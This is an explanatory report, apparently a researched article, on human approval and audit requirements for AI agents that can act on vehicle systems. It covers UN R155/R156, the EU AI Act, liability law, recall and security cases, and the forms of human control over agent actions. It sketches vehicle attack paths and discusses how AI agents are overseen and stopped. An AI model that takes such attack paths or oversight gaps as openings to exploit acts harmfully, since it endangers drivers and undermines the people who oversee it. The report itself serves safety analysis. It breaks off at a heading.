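# Human Oversight and Provenance Requirements for AI Agents That Act on Security-Critical Vehicle Systems

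## How can an AI agent affect the safety of a vehicle?

Human oversight and provenance requirements for AI agents in vehicles are legal rules and engineering measures that determine which of an agent's actions a person must approve, and what evidence must exist of where a command or a piece of software came from. Carmakers can now change a car's software remotely, years after selling it, and they have started to give AI systems access to some of the car's functions. An agent with such access can do harm without steering the car. Switching off the wrong lamp can be enough, and so can a faulty update that thousands of owners install on the same evening.

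### The agent and the machine it reaches

An AI agent is a system built on a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Gemini) that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a sequence of actions through software tools. Each request it makes to an outside program is a tool call. Reading a battery's temperature takes one tool call, and sending an update to a whole fleet may also take only one. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's work as a loop in which it takes in the current state of its surroundings, works out a next step, acts, and adds the outcome to its memory before starting again.

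An AI agent can put together a sequence of steps that nobody has tried, whereas older automation, such as a script on a carmaker's server, runs steps that an engineer wrote and tested, in the same order each time. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent may also act on its own wrong answer, read the result and base the next step on the mistake. Al-Refai and colleagues point out that errors can build up this way over repeated rounds and that some actions are irreversible.

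Small computers called electronic control units (ECUs) run vehicle functions such as braking and steering. They exchange messages over internal networks, the best known of which is the Controller Area Network (CAN) bus. A gateway is an ECU that passes or blocks messages between these networks. A telematics unit connects the vehicle through the mobile phone network to the back end, the maker's or operator's servers that exchange data, commands and software with vehicles.

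An over-the-air update is software sent to a car by radio, without a visit to a workshop. Tesla began sending such updates to its Model S in 2012, and Digital Trends reports that they are now common among both premium and mainstream makes because they cost less than a workshop visit and get repairs to drivers sooner. A back end can also send short commands, for example to warm the cabin before a journey. Unlike an update, which changes how the car behaves from then on, a command changes what the car is doing at that moment.

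### From a security fault to a hazard

A security fault in an office usually ends in stolen data or a day without email, but in a car only a few steps separate a fault from an injury. Eslami and Yu (2025) describe those steps layer by layer in *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles*. ECUs, gateways and internal networks turn decisions into movement, so an attacker who forges CAN messages or alters an ECU's software can directly change braking, steering or propulsion. An attacker who floods the network can keep essential commands from arriving in time. Attackers first need access, which a seemingly harmless entertainment system or phone app may provide. An intruder in the back end may reach an entire fleet with one malicious update.

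The severity of the harm depends on what the car is doing. Losing drive power is a nuisance in a driveway but can cause a collision in the fast lane of a motorway, and a server that sends the same command to every car may lack data on which situation each car is in. Honest mistakes and defensive actions can also cause harm this way. Someone who shuts down an ECU because an intruder may have taken it over also shuts down whatever that ECU was doing for the driver.

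A safety-affecting action is any action that can change how a vehicle drives, brakes, steers, warns or receives software, either directly or through the maker's servers. The definition includes receiving software because a car that no longer accepts updates cannot get later software fixes.

### Four routes from agent to vehicle

An AI agent can affect a vehicle's safety most directly through a dashboard assistant that turns spoken requests into operations of the car. Many cars already have language models in the dashboard. General Motors (GM) is rolling out Google's Gemini to its American models from 2022 onward, and T3's *Millions of Android Automotive cars are finally getting Gemini* reports that more than four million cars are eligible. The functions listed in HotHardware's *Google Expands Gemini AI to Cars With Built-In Android* are mild: navigation, messages, music, and questions about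 the owner's manual and the state of the battery. Walford (2026) reports in *GM to Build It’s Own AI in-Dash Assistant* that GM plans to introduce its own assistant later in 2026, to run alongside Gemini.

BMW has announced a new assistant that uses the language model in Amazon's Alexa+. Fleetpoint's *BMW Intelligent Personal Assistant expanded to include Amazon Alexa+* lists operating vehicle functions among its capabilities. It will be available first to iX3 owners in Germany and the United States, starting in the second half of 2026. Drivers will no longer need predefined commands. This is convenient for them, but it makes safety checks harder because engineers can no longer list every phrase the car accepts and check what each one does.

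In February 2026, the driver of a Lynk & Co Z20 on a motorway in China at night asked by voice for the reading lights to be turned off, and the headlights went off instead. CarNewsChina (2026) reports that the driver asked several times for light, but each time the system replied that it could not complete the operation. The car hit a guardrail. Lynk & Co apologised and released an update. According to the company's statement, as carried by Global Times, drivers can now turn off the headlights only by hand while the car is moving.

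Owners of other electric cars then tried turning off their headlights by voice. *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command* (Ismail, 2026) reports that direct requests to turn off the headlights mostly failed, but vague requests about "all" the lights worked on some models. This suggests that the manufacturers had blocked certain wordings but still let the assistant control the headlights. Lynk & Co's fix restricted control of the headlights themselves, so the wording of a request makes no difference. The published accounts do not establish that a language model handled the command, so the case is direct evidence only about voice control of a safety function and applies to AI agents only by analogy.

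A second route starts in the back end, with an agent that has permission to send commands or updates. It might choose which cars get a new software version, monitor the error reports that come back, and stop or widen the release. No carmaker is publicly known to let an agent do this to customers' cars, but agents that act do exist elsewhere in the business. A National Law Review article on the car industry in 2026 distinguishes systems that recommend from systems that act, such as a purchasing agent that executes orders by itself. In software terms, executing an update campaign is not very different from executing a purchase order, but a bad update could leave a driver without power on a motorway rather than just cost money.

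The third route is through the vehicle security operations centre, the team and systems that watch a fleet for cyberattacks and respond to them. An agent there might compare logs from thousands of cars, conclude that an attack is under way, and contain it by cutting a connection or changing a setting. As far as public evidence shows, such agents are still at the research stage. Eslami and Yu note growing interest in agents that detect attacks, but object that this work assumes the agents themselves are safe and secure. Containing an attack is also harder than detecting one, because the agent needs authority over cars and its mistakes can do more than waste an analyst's time.

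The last and slowest route is through vehicle code that an agent writes or reviews. The agent never acts on a car directly, and its mistakes may not reach the road until long after it has finished. An article in The National Law Review lists writing and reviewing vehicle code among carmakers' uses of AI in 2026, and reports that BMW plans to extend agentic AI into vehicle development. The article does not give the share of that code that ends up in braking or steering ECUs, which would be the most useful figure here. A reviewing agent's errors are especially hard to notice because the agent leaves behind only an approval, which looks like any other.

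None of the agents on the four routes drives the vehicle. They act occasionally and in separate steps, so a person could at least review a step before it happens. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver, within stated conditions. It corrects steering and speed many times a second, too often for a person to approve each correction. Eslami and Yu also distinguish agents from driving automation. They grade agents from 0, for fixed rules without memory or planning, to 5, for agents that set their own goals. They treat this grade as independent of how far the car drives itself, so a conventional car with a human driver can carry a very capable agent.

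In some research designs, the line between agents that drive and agents that do not is less clear. Eslami and Yu propose a "Driving Strategy Agent" that suggests lane changes and following distances, with a fixed, rule-based check between its suggestions and the controls. An agent that does not drive can also alter an automated driving system (ADS), for instance by sending it its next update.

### How far one action in the back end reaches

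Two recent cases give a sense of the scale of the possible effects, although neither is reported to have involved an AI agent. On Friday 10 October 2025, Jeep released an over-the-air update for its Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids. Over the weekend, owners reported error messages, sudden loss of power on the road and cars that would not move (Bell, 2025, *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs*).

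Jeep's maker, FCA US, filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. The company counted 24,238 vehicles as potentially involved and estimated that all of them had the defect. It identified them from its records of who had received the update. By 14 October the regulator had over 200 complaints. As of 15 October, FCA US knew of 111 customer assistance records and 69 field reports, but no accidents or injuries.

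The faulty software belonged to the telematics unit, which handles the car's connection to the outside and has no part in moving it. After the update, communication between that unit and the processor that controls the hybrid drive could be incomplete. The processor could then reset itself, and a reset on the road could cut drive power without warning. A person or an agent that sorted updates by the name of the unit they go to might well have rated this one low risk.

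The evidence that Jeep withdrew the update is weaker, because the recall report does not mention a withdrawal. Bell relies on an internal message to dealers that surfaced on social media. According to that message, Jeep cancelled the update once its engineers knew of the problem and sent out a correction on Saturday evening that restored the old version. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes a Jeep support representative who told owners on a forum that Jeep cancelled the update the same day it was released. FCA US told the regulator only of an interim fix through "an update to the backend policy", which may or may not be the same measure. On 23 October dealers still could not sell the affected cars, and FCA US's *New Safety Recall Advanced Communication* (2025) described the final remedy as still under development.

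Owners had, in a sense, approved the original update, since it installed only after they tapped a message on the screen. One of them told The Stack that he had clicked yes "without really thinking about it", though thinking about it would probably not have revealed the problem. The correction installed without asking owners, and needed only a car that was switched on, with good phone coverage, for about ten minutes. The same channel caused the damage and undid most of it within a couple of days.

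The other case involves remote access that nobody is known to have misused. Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding county of Akershus, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, cut off from outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL. Only the Yutong bus could receive over-the-air updates. Ruter reports in *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* that Yutong could reach the bus's control system for battery and power supply over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could, in theory, stop the bus or put it out of operation. Separately, experts found weaknesses in a Chinese update platform whose clients include Yutong, and the provider has since dealt with them.

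Press coverage claimed more than Ruter's test showed. electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses* (2025) criticizes a German outlet for claiming that 850 buses could be remotely controlled from China. Yutong denied that software could manipulate steering, braking or acceleration, according to electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025). That denial does not contradict Ruter's finding, which was about the power supply.

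A second statement by the company conflicts more directly with Ruter's description. In Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, Yutong says that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and only to comfort, interface and diagnostic functions. Both may be right if Ruter is describing what the connection allows and Yutong is describing what it does with it. For anyone considering giving an agent such a connection, Ruter's description is the one to plan for, because a company's usual practices do not restrict a program that holds its keys.

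The bus has only one connection to the internet, which makes it easy to isolate. As a countermeasure, Ruter is now installing mechanisms that can delay incoming signals so that its staff can see an update before the bus receives it.

### Forty thousand cars and a suspect gateway

In a hypothetical case, a carmaker runs an AI agent in its vehicle security operations centre. At 2 a.m. on a Sunday, the agent finds that the network gateways in sixty cars have been sending diagnostic requests that no workshop ordered. Another 39,940 cars have the same gateway and software. An intruder may have taken over the gateways, or a supplier's test tool may have malfunctioned, and the logs are consistent with both. Most of the cars are parked, but some are on the road. The agent has five tool calls to choose from.

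| Action | What it changes | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Log the finding | Nothing in any car | An attack, if there is one, goes on |
| Alert an analyst | Nothing in any car | The analyst is busy, or doubts the alert |
| Block a remote service, such as unlocking by phone | The back end refuses these requests for all 40,000 cars | Owners cannot get into their cars |
| Push a new gateway configuration | Every gateway gets new rules on which messages may pass | A wrong rule stops a message that another ECU needs |
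| Immobilise the cars | Cars will not start, or in a bad design lose power while moving | People are stranded, or crash |

The example is hard because waiting can do harm. If the intruder is real, they may compromise more cars each minute, and the person best placed to judge may be asleep. The new configuration also has to pass through the suspect gateway, as does the car's confirmation that it has applied the new rules.

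Four kinds of safeguard affect what the agent may do next. A human approval point is a step where an action cannot go ahead until a named person allows it. A guard is software outside the agent that allows or refuses each proposed action by rules the agent cannot change. An audit trail is the ordered record of what people and programs requested, proposed, checked, approved and did, kept so that others can reconstruct events later. A provenance record is evidence of where a command, message or piece of software came from and what happened to it on the way.

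## What do vehicle and AI laws already require?

Laws already require carmakers to monitor their cars for attacks, respond to those they find and document the software they send out. In the EU, a court will also be able to order a carmaker to hand over evidence if someone sues over an injury from a car that went on sale after 9 December 2026. None of these laws specifies who must approve a security agent's next tool call when it finds sixty suspect gateways at 2 a.m. Legislators wrote most of them before carmakers considered giving this work to a language model. The EU AI Act has rules on human oversight, but it leaves vehicles largely to vehicle law.

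### Watching the fleet under Regulation 155

The main vehicle cybersecurity rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). In Europe and many other markets, a vehicle model must meet these rules to get type approval, the official clearance its maker needs to sell it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), or R155, covers cars, lorries, buses, trailers and motorcycles that have at least one ECU (paragraph 1.1). According to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide by the security vendor VicOne, it has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since 7 July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026.

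A maker first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the processes and responsibilities it uses to handle cyber risk (2.3). The certificate lasts at most three years (6.7). With it, the maker can apply for approval of a vehicle type (7.3.1), and the authority then tests a vehicle to check that it has the security measures described in the maker's documents (5.1.2).

The management system must include processes to monitor for, detect and respond to attacks (7.2.2.2(g)). Monitoring must be continual, cover cars already on the road, and be able to find attacks in vehicle data and logs (7.2.2.4). If a threat needs a response, the maker must deal with it "within a reasonable timeframe" (7.2.2.3). The vehicle type must have "data forensic capability" so that attempted or successful attacks can be analysed (7.3.7(c)). At least once a year, the maker must report its monitoring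 results to the authority, including any new attacks, and confirm that its countermeasures still work (7.4.1). If the maker's reports or response fall short, the authority can withdraw the certificate (7.4.2).

These duties favour a fast response. A maker that waited until Monday to act on the forty thousand cars might have to explain why the delay was reasonable, while a maker whose agent acted within a minute would have no delay to justify. R155 does not also require a person to check a response before it reaches the cars.

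Annex 5, which lists threats and countermeasures, comes closer to an agent's daily work. Its Part C deals with systems outside the vehicle, such as the back end. The threats include staff who abuse their privileges on a back-end server (1.1), manipulation of remote functions such as an immobiliser (16.1) and false configuration parameters for key functions such as the brakes (25.1). Countermeasure M18 limits users to the least access their role requires. M19 requires security procedures that include logging actions and access "related to the management of the security functions". The maker must implement the countermeasures relevant to the risks it has identified. If a listed measure does not fit, the maker must find another (7.3.4).

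An agent that rewrites a gateway's rules is managing a security function, so on a natural reading of M19 the maker must log what it does. It is less clear whether the maker must also log an agent that warms cabins or schedules updates. Annex 5 lists M18 and M19 under "unintended human actions", which suggests that the drafters were thinking of employees. A maker could treat the agent as one more user with a narrow role, which seems sensible, but R155 leaves the choice open.

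Under paragraph 6.9 of R155, a maker must inform the authority of any change that affects the relevance of its certificate. Replacing the people who judge alerts with an AI agent seems to qualify, but R155 gives no examples, so makers and authorities have to decide together which changes count.

R155 is weakest on failures that involve no attacker, because it defines cyber security as protection from cyber threats (2.2). No attacker was involved when the Lynk & Co driver's request about the reading lights turned off his headlights. The same would be true if an agent stopped a fleet because it misread a log. The maker's processes for responding to attacks might cover the agent's error, but Annex 5 has no entry for a defender's own mistake.

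The management system must cover a vehicle type until the last one is off the road (2.7, 7.2.2.1), but regulators are unsure of the legal basis for these duties once production has ended. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects vehicle regulators' documents, summarises a request for guidance on the legal basis of such provisions and on which authority they address, with R155 among the examples. An agent that maintains cars no longer in production would face this uncertainty.

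### The legal role of ISO/SAE 21434

R155 does not require vehicle makers to follow ISO/SAE 21434, the international engineering standard for vehicle cybersecurity, and doing so does not guarantee compliance with R155. The standard appears in R155 only once, in a footnote to paragraph 5.3.1, as an example of what an authority's examiners should know about.

The standard still matters in practice. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, says that the requirements of R155 "can be closely mapped" to it, so a maker that follows the standard will have much of the evidence an examiner wants to see. The maker can also require suppliers by contract to follow the standard, which matters because a supplier may well build the agent.

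### Documenting updates under Regulation 156

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), or R156, follows the same pattern for software updates. The maker needs a certificate for its update management system and then approval for each vehicle type. The definition of an update includes changes to configuration parameters, so the new gateway rules in the example would probably count as an update.

The maker's documentation must describe an update's purpose, the vehicle functions it may affect, whether any of these have type approval, and the conditions for installing it. It must also confirm that the installation will be safe and secure and that the update has passed verification and validation (7.1.2.5). According to slides by the engineering company Intecs Solutions (2021), the main requirements for the vehicle itself are to protect the authenticity and integrity of updates, install them only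 with sufficient power, and restore the vehicle's functions if an update fails.

R156 requires makers to inform drivers about updates but not to get their consent. Before an update, the maker must be able to tell drivers what it is for, how long it should take and which functions may be unavailable (7.2.2.2), and afterwards whether it succeeded (7.2.2.4). If installing an update during a journey could be unsafe, the maker must show how it will stop anyone from driving the car during installation (7.2.2.3).

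Paragraph 7.1.4.2 is the closest that either regulation comes to a human approval point. If an over-the-air update needs a skilled step, such as recalibrating a sensor, it may go ahead only when a person with that skill is present or in control of the process. But the requirement depends on whether the update needs such a step, not on the harm a mistake could do. An update to 40,000 gateways that needs no skilled step falls outside it, even if a fault would strand every owner.

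The Jeep update of October 2025 is a useful test of R156, although the regulation does not apply in the United States. The duty to restore a vehicle's functions applies to updates that fail or stop midway. It would not have helped here, because Jeep's update installed properly and disturbed the hybrid drive only afterwards. The duty to document which functions an update might affect seems more likely to have helped, but if the person responsible had overlooked the hybrid drive, the documentation would have looked complete despite the omission.

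A later version of R156, the 01 series of amendments, may require makers to change their management systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025). Makers planning to use an agent for updates should therefore compare the 2021 text with the newer one.

### Does R155 already require an agent's full trail?

Al-Refai and colleagues call for one recoverable chain of records that connects a user's request, the data an agent retrieved, its intermediate reasoning, its tool calls, the results of checks, any human approval and the final action. They say carmakers already have to keep such a chain for their software, and they name R155 and ISO/SAE 21434 as rules that require this "end-to-end traceability". If that were right, carmakers would only have to apply existing law to their agents.

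R155 does not support the claim, and the word "traceability" does not appear in it. The nearest requirements are data to support the analysis of attacks (7.2.2.2(h)), forensic capability (7.3.7(c)) and the logging in M19. A manufacturer could plausibly meet all of them with a log entry showing that a service account sent a new gateway configuration at 2.07 a.m. Investigators would learn from it what happened and when, but not which logs the agent had read, why it ruled out a faulty test tool, or whether anyone allowed the step. R155 also sets no retention period for such entries, since its ten-year rule covers the documents behind the approval (3.3).

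R156 is a better candidate because it requires documentation for updates, but that documentation describes the update, not how a person or system decided to send it. ISO/SAE 21434 cannot impose a legal duty through R155, which mentions the standard only in a footnote.

The survey's claim concerns vehicle software, not agents. In their chapter on vehicles and robots, Al-Refai and colleagues write more carefully that the same rules "do not specify how to reconstruct the agentic chain", which fits the legal texts much better than the first claim does.

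### New rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum adopted two sets of rules on automated driving systems, which are similar in technical content but differ in legal force. One is a UN Regulation under a 1958 treaty, like R155 and R156, and will become part of type approval in the countries that apply it. The other is a global technical regulation (GTR) under a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States and China. A GTR does not bind carmakers until a country puts it into national law.

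The vote record reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) shows that the EU, the United States, China, Japan, the United Kingdom and seven others voted for the GTR, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. The GTR entered the treaty's Global Registry the same day, and a later document on GlobalAutoRegs lists it as number 26.

The UN Regulation is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, still calls it a draft and gives its number as 185 in square brackets. The treaty's members have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force on the same day, about 30 January 2027 at the earliest. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the wait would be roughly one month, which does not fit the notice. The timing of Regulation 175, on drivers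 who press the wrong pedal, supports the longer wait. According to the United Nations, its notice went out on 23 December 2024, and it entered into force on 23 June 2025.

The new rules combine several requirements rather than setting a single pass mark. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft GTR, emphasizes the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. UN News reports that the maker must also have an audited safety management system covering the whole life of the driving system. After launch, the maker must monitor and report on how the vehicles perform, and the vehicles must carry a data recorder. Draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs explains which occurrences a maker has to report.

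These rules affect the agents discussed here indirectly, because they apply to vehicles whose software does the driving, and none of the agents on the four routes drives. An agent that sends new software to a robotaxi would be changing the system that the safety case describes, so the maker would have good reason to include the agent in its safety management system. The rules would not apply to an agent that sends software to a conventional car. National law can add further requirements. Germany, for example, requires a human technical supervisor for driverless vehicles.

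More rules may follow. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the international motoring federation FIA, describes the June texts as the start of an evolving framework. The working group that drafted them expects at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A separate UN group is collecting examples of AI in vehicle safety systems and plans to submit a reference document for the World Forum's June 2027 session, according to its report on GlobalAutoRegs. One presentation on GlobalAutoRegs proposes adding an "AI Management System" to the existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and updates. It would cover change control and monitoring in operation, so an agent in the back end would fall under it.

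### How the EU AI Act reaches vehicles

High-risk AI in vehicles under EU type approval does not have to comply with Articles 12 and 14 of the EU AI Act of 2024, although people often claim that it does. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of automatically recording events over their lifetime. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, and override or stop them.

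Under Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by an EU law listed in Annex I and requires third-party assessment. Section B of Annex I includes the two central laws on vehicle approval, Regulations 2018/858 and 2019/2144. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk systems related to Section B products from most of the Act. In the 2024 text, only Article 6(1), Articles 102 to 109, Article 112 and a conditional rule on regulatory test environments apply to these systems, which leaves out Articles 12 and 14.

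Articles 107 and 109 of the AI Act bring its requirements into vehicle law indirectly, through the European Commission's detailed rules on vehicle approval. When the Commission adopts such rules for AI systems that are safety components, the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, including Articles 12 and 14, "shall be taken into account". The European Commission's *Article 107* covers rules under Regulation 2018/858, and its *Article 109* covers rules under Regulation 2019/2144.

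The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, left this route in place. The European Commission's copy of Article 109, taken from the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, marks no change. The article is also strong evidence against the common claim that these requirements already bind vehicle makers directly, because a duty to consider them in future vehicle rules would then make little sense.

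The phrase "taken into account" would let the Commission copy the logging duty into vehicle law, write a lighter version, or conclude that existing vehicle rules already do enough. One place it could act is *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which it adopted under Regulation 2019/2144. Articles 107 and 109 also refer only to Section 2, so they don't require the Commission to consider the duties in Section 3 for companies that use an AI system. Those duties include assigning competent people to oversee the system and keeping its logs for at least six months (Article 26).

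Even a full transfer of Article 14 into vehicle law would not create points at which a human must approve an action. The article is about the ability to intervene, and a maker could satisfy much of it with a good display and a stop button. Article 14(5) goes further only for remote biometric identification, where the user may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The EU has not extended this mandatory check to vehicles.

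Article 2(2) exempts only high-risk systems, so the Act still covers other vehicle AI. For example, a dashboard assistant that only plays music and answers questions about the manual falls under Article 50, which requires its provider to make clear that the driver is dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. If the same assistant can also switch off the headlights, it may count as a safety component. It may then no longer fall directly under the Act but under vehicle law, which does not yet have an equivalent disclosure rule.

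### An agent on the maker's servers

The agent in the security operations centre is a harder case because it runs on a server and no part of it is in the approved vehicle. The law can be read in two ways here, and no court is known to have chosen between them.

On one reading, the agent is a safety component of the car, because the Act's definition in Article 3(14) includes components whose failure endangers people, and a wrong command to immobilise a moving car would endanger people. The agent would then be high-risk under Article 6(1), but Article 2(2) would again exempt it from Articles 12 and 14 because it is part of a vehicle.

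On the other reading, a program on a server is not a component of the car, so it could be high-risk only if it fell under Annex III, a separate list of sensitive uses. Point 2 of that list covers safety components used in managing and operating road traffic. A carmaker that protects its own fleet does not manage road traffic in the ordinary sense. Under Recital 55, which explains the provision, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components.

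Under both readings, Articles 12 and 14 do not directly bind a typical security agent. The second reading is less certain, because an agent that can immobilise cars may no longer serve cybersecurity alone. An operator that let an agent direct traffic for a city would probably come under Annex III. Articles 12, 14 and 26 would then apply in full, since the exemption in Article 2(2) covers only systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1).

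R155 already covers a vehicle maker's servers through Part C of Annex 5. NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, also requires risk management and incident reports from motor vehicle manufacturers above a certain size. Neither law requires a person to approve an agent's actions.

### Liability and the duty to disclose evidence

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies after harm has occurred. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to govern cars sold before then. The new directive does not require logs or approvals, but it changes the liability a maker may face without them.

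Software is now a product in its own right (Article 4), so an injured person can claim over a faulty program as well as a faulty brake disc. A digital service that a product needs for one of its functions counts as a component, which could include the service that lets a driver unlock the car by phone. A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. Under Article 11(2), it loses this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a related service within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. This would include a harmful update that a maker's agent sent in the car's fifth year.

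Under Article 9, once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and trade secrets are protected. If the maker fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective (Article 10(2)(a)), although the maker can try to rebut this.

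The words "at its disposal" leave a loophole, because a maker that never recorded why its agent acted has nothing to hand over. Keeping few records is still risky. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove a defect or its link to the injury, and the claimant shows that these are likely, the court must presume them (Article 10(4)). A maker without records would then have little evidence to rebut the presumption. The maker also cannot know in advance whether its agent's logs will help or hurt its case. The directive therefore gives makers a financial reason to keep good records, but it leaves the content and format to them.

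### The United States and China

The United States has no type approval. Carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA intervenes mainly after a defect appears, as it did with Jeep. A carmaker that decides a car has a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days under the Part 573 rules, which FCA US followed. NHTSA's 2022 cybersecurity guidance is voluntary, and a separate federal rule restricts certain vehicle software based on its Chinese or Russian origin. An American carmaker could therefore put an agent in charge of its updates without asking NHTSA first, but it would have to recall the cars if the agent's work made them unsafe. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the American delegate announced at a January 2026 meeting that the United States would publish the draft GTR on automated driving for public comment.

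China relies more on checks before release. Its mandatory standards on vehicle cybersecurity and software updates, GB 44495-2024 and GB 44496-2024, have applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026 and are largely similar in scope to R155 and R156. A government notice of February 2025 also requires manufacturers to file over-the-air updates with the authorities before sending them out. An official may therefore see a description of an update that an agent has prepared, which American law does not guarantee. At the same meeting in January, the Chinese delegate described a national rule on automated driving that builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions.

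### From actions to gaps

The table below applies the European rules to actions from the example and the four routes. It omits Articles 12 and 14 of the AI Act because, on the most likely reading, they do not apply directly to any of these agents.

| Action by an agent | Applicable rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Log a suspected attack or alert an analyst | R155, 7.2.2.2(g) and 7.2.2.4 | No set content or retention period for the agent's own records |
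| Block a remote service, such as unlocking by phone | R155, 7.2.2.3 and countermeasures M19 and M20 (controls on remote access) | No named person has to approve it |
| Push a new gateway configuration | R155, M19; R156, 7.1.2.5 | The maker documents the update, but not the agent's reasons or who allowed it |
| Immobilise cars | R155, M20; Product Liability Directive after an injury | No express duty to check first whether a car is moving |
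| Write code for an ECU | R156, 7.1.2.5(i), on verification and validation | No duty to record that an agent wrote the code |
| Update an automated driving system | R156; Regulation 185 once it is in force | Regulation 185 applies from about 30 January 2027 at the earliest |
| Switch off the headlights after mishearing the driver | Product Liability Directive after an injury | R155 is about attacks, and nobody attacked |

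## Which actions should wait for a human?

Vehicle and AI law largely leaves carmakers to decide which of an agent's actions need a person's approval. The choice depends on how much harm the action could do if the agent is wrong, and how much harm an attack or a fault could do while the agent waits for an answer. Reading a log never needs approval. An agent should never be able to cut the drive power of a moving car, even with approval. Most other actions fall between these two, and asking a person beforehand is only one way to control them.

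### Six forms of control and their delays

| Form of control | What people do | Delay before the action |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | One person allows or refuses the proposed action | Minutes if someone is on duty, up to an hour if someone has to wake up and log in |
| Approval by two people | Both must allow the action | As long as the slower of the two takes |
| Veto window | Anyone on duty can stop the action during a set period, after which it goes ahead | The length of the window, for example ten minutes |
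| Advance approval of a playbook | People approve a fixed response to a defined trigger, weeks before it is needed | Seconds |
| Power to stop | Someone watches and can halt the action while it is under way | None |
| Review afterwards | Someone reads the record and corrects what went wrong | None |

The times are rough estimates for a night shift, not measurements. A second approver protects against one person's haste or bad faith, but the extra wait is worthwhile mainly for irreversible actions.

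Under a veto window, the agent acts unless someone objects in time, so silence counts as consent. That may be reasonable on a weekday afternoon, but at 2 a.m. on a Sunday silence probably means the analyst is asleep. A veto window suits minor actions, such as restarting the telematics unit of a parked car, where a colleague may know a reason to wait and little goes wrong if nobody objects.

A playbook lets people approve a response before an attack instead of during one. The approvers decide what triggers the response, what it does, how many cars it may affect and when it ends automatically. An agent following a playbook cannot put together steps that nobody has tried. It only decides whether the trigger has occurred, and it can still get that wrong.

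Much of Article 14 of the AI Act concerns the power to stop an AI system, but a stop button is useless against an action that takes a second. A single tool call can send a configuration to 40,000 cars before anyone has read the log. A stop button works better on slow actions, and a manufacturer can deliberately slow an update by sending it to a hundred cars first and waiting a day before sending it to the rest.

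### Security analysts disagree about automatic containment

People who defend office networks already have to decide which actions should wait for a human. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from security operations centres at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. All 25 had used language models, but none of the interview questions concerned cars.

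One analyst argued that acting late is riskier than acting on a model's mistake, and gave the example of a user account locked in error, which an administrator can unlock the next day. Another analyst thought automated actions were too risky and doubted they were feasible. The security chiefs in the study saw automation as unavoidable because their systems raise billions of alerts a day. One of them, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, already uses a language model to sort alerts about accounts that log in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

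A manager of one centre said a wrong containment could block a legitimate business partner or isolate a critical server. The same manager had seen a model repeatedly flag the company's nightly backups as suspicious, because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft to anyone who doesn't know the schedule. The sixty gateways could be a similar case, since unexpected diagnostic requests at 2 a.m. look like an intrusion to an agent that has no information about the supplier's test tool.

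The analyst who favoured speed was thinking of a locked account, which inconveniences its owner for a morning. The same analyst might have been more cautious about a critical server. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about which action the agent takes, and a carmaker can decide separately for each action whether the agent should wait for a human.

Most of the practitioners wanted models to lean toward false alarms and leave the final check to people. This also works well for alerts in a vehicle security operations centre, where an analyst can check a false alarm in a few minutes. It is too dangerous for containment, because a false alarm that immobilises cars can strand or injure people. An agent should therefore need much more evidence to act on a car than to alert an analyst.

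The interviews record practitioners' opinions and do not measure the results of automatic containment. The practitioners volunteered for a study about language models, so they may be more interested in such tools than their colleagues. Still, one of their existing rules transfers easily. An analyst said that one person writes a playbook and the team releases it only after at least two people have approved it.

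### What should decide

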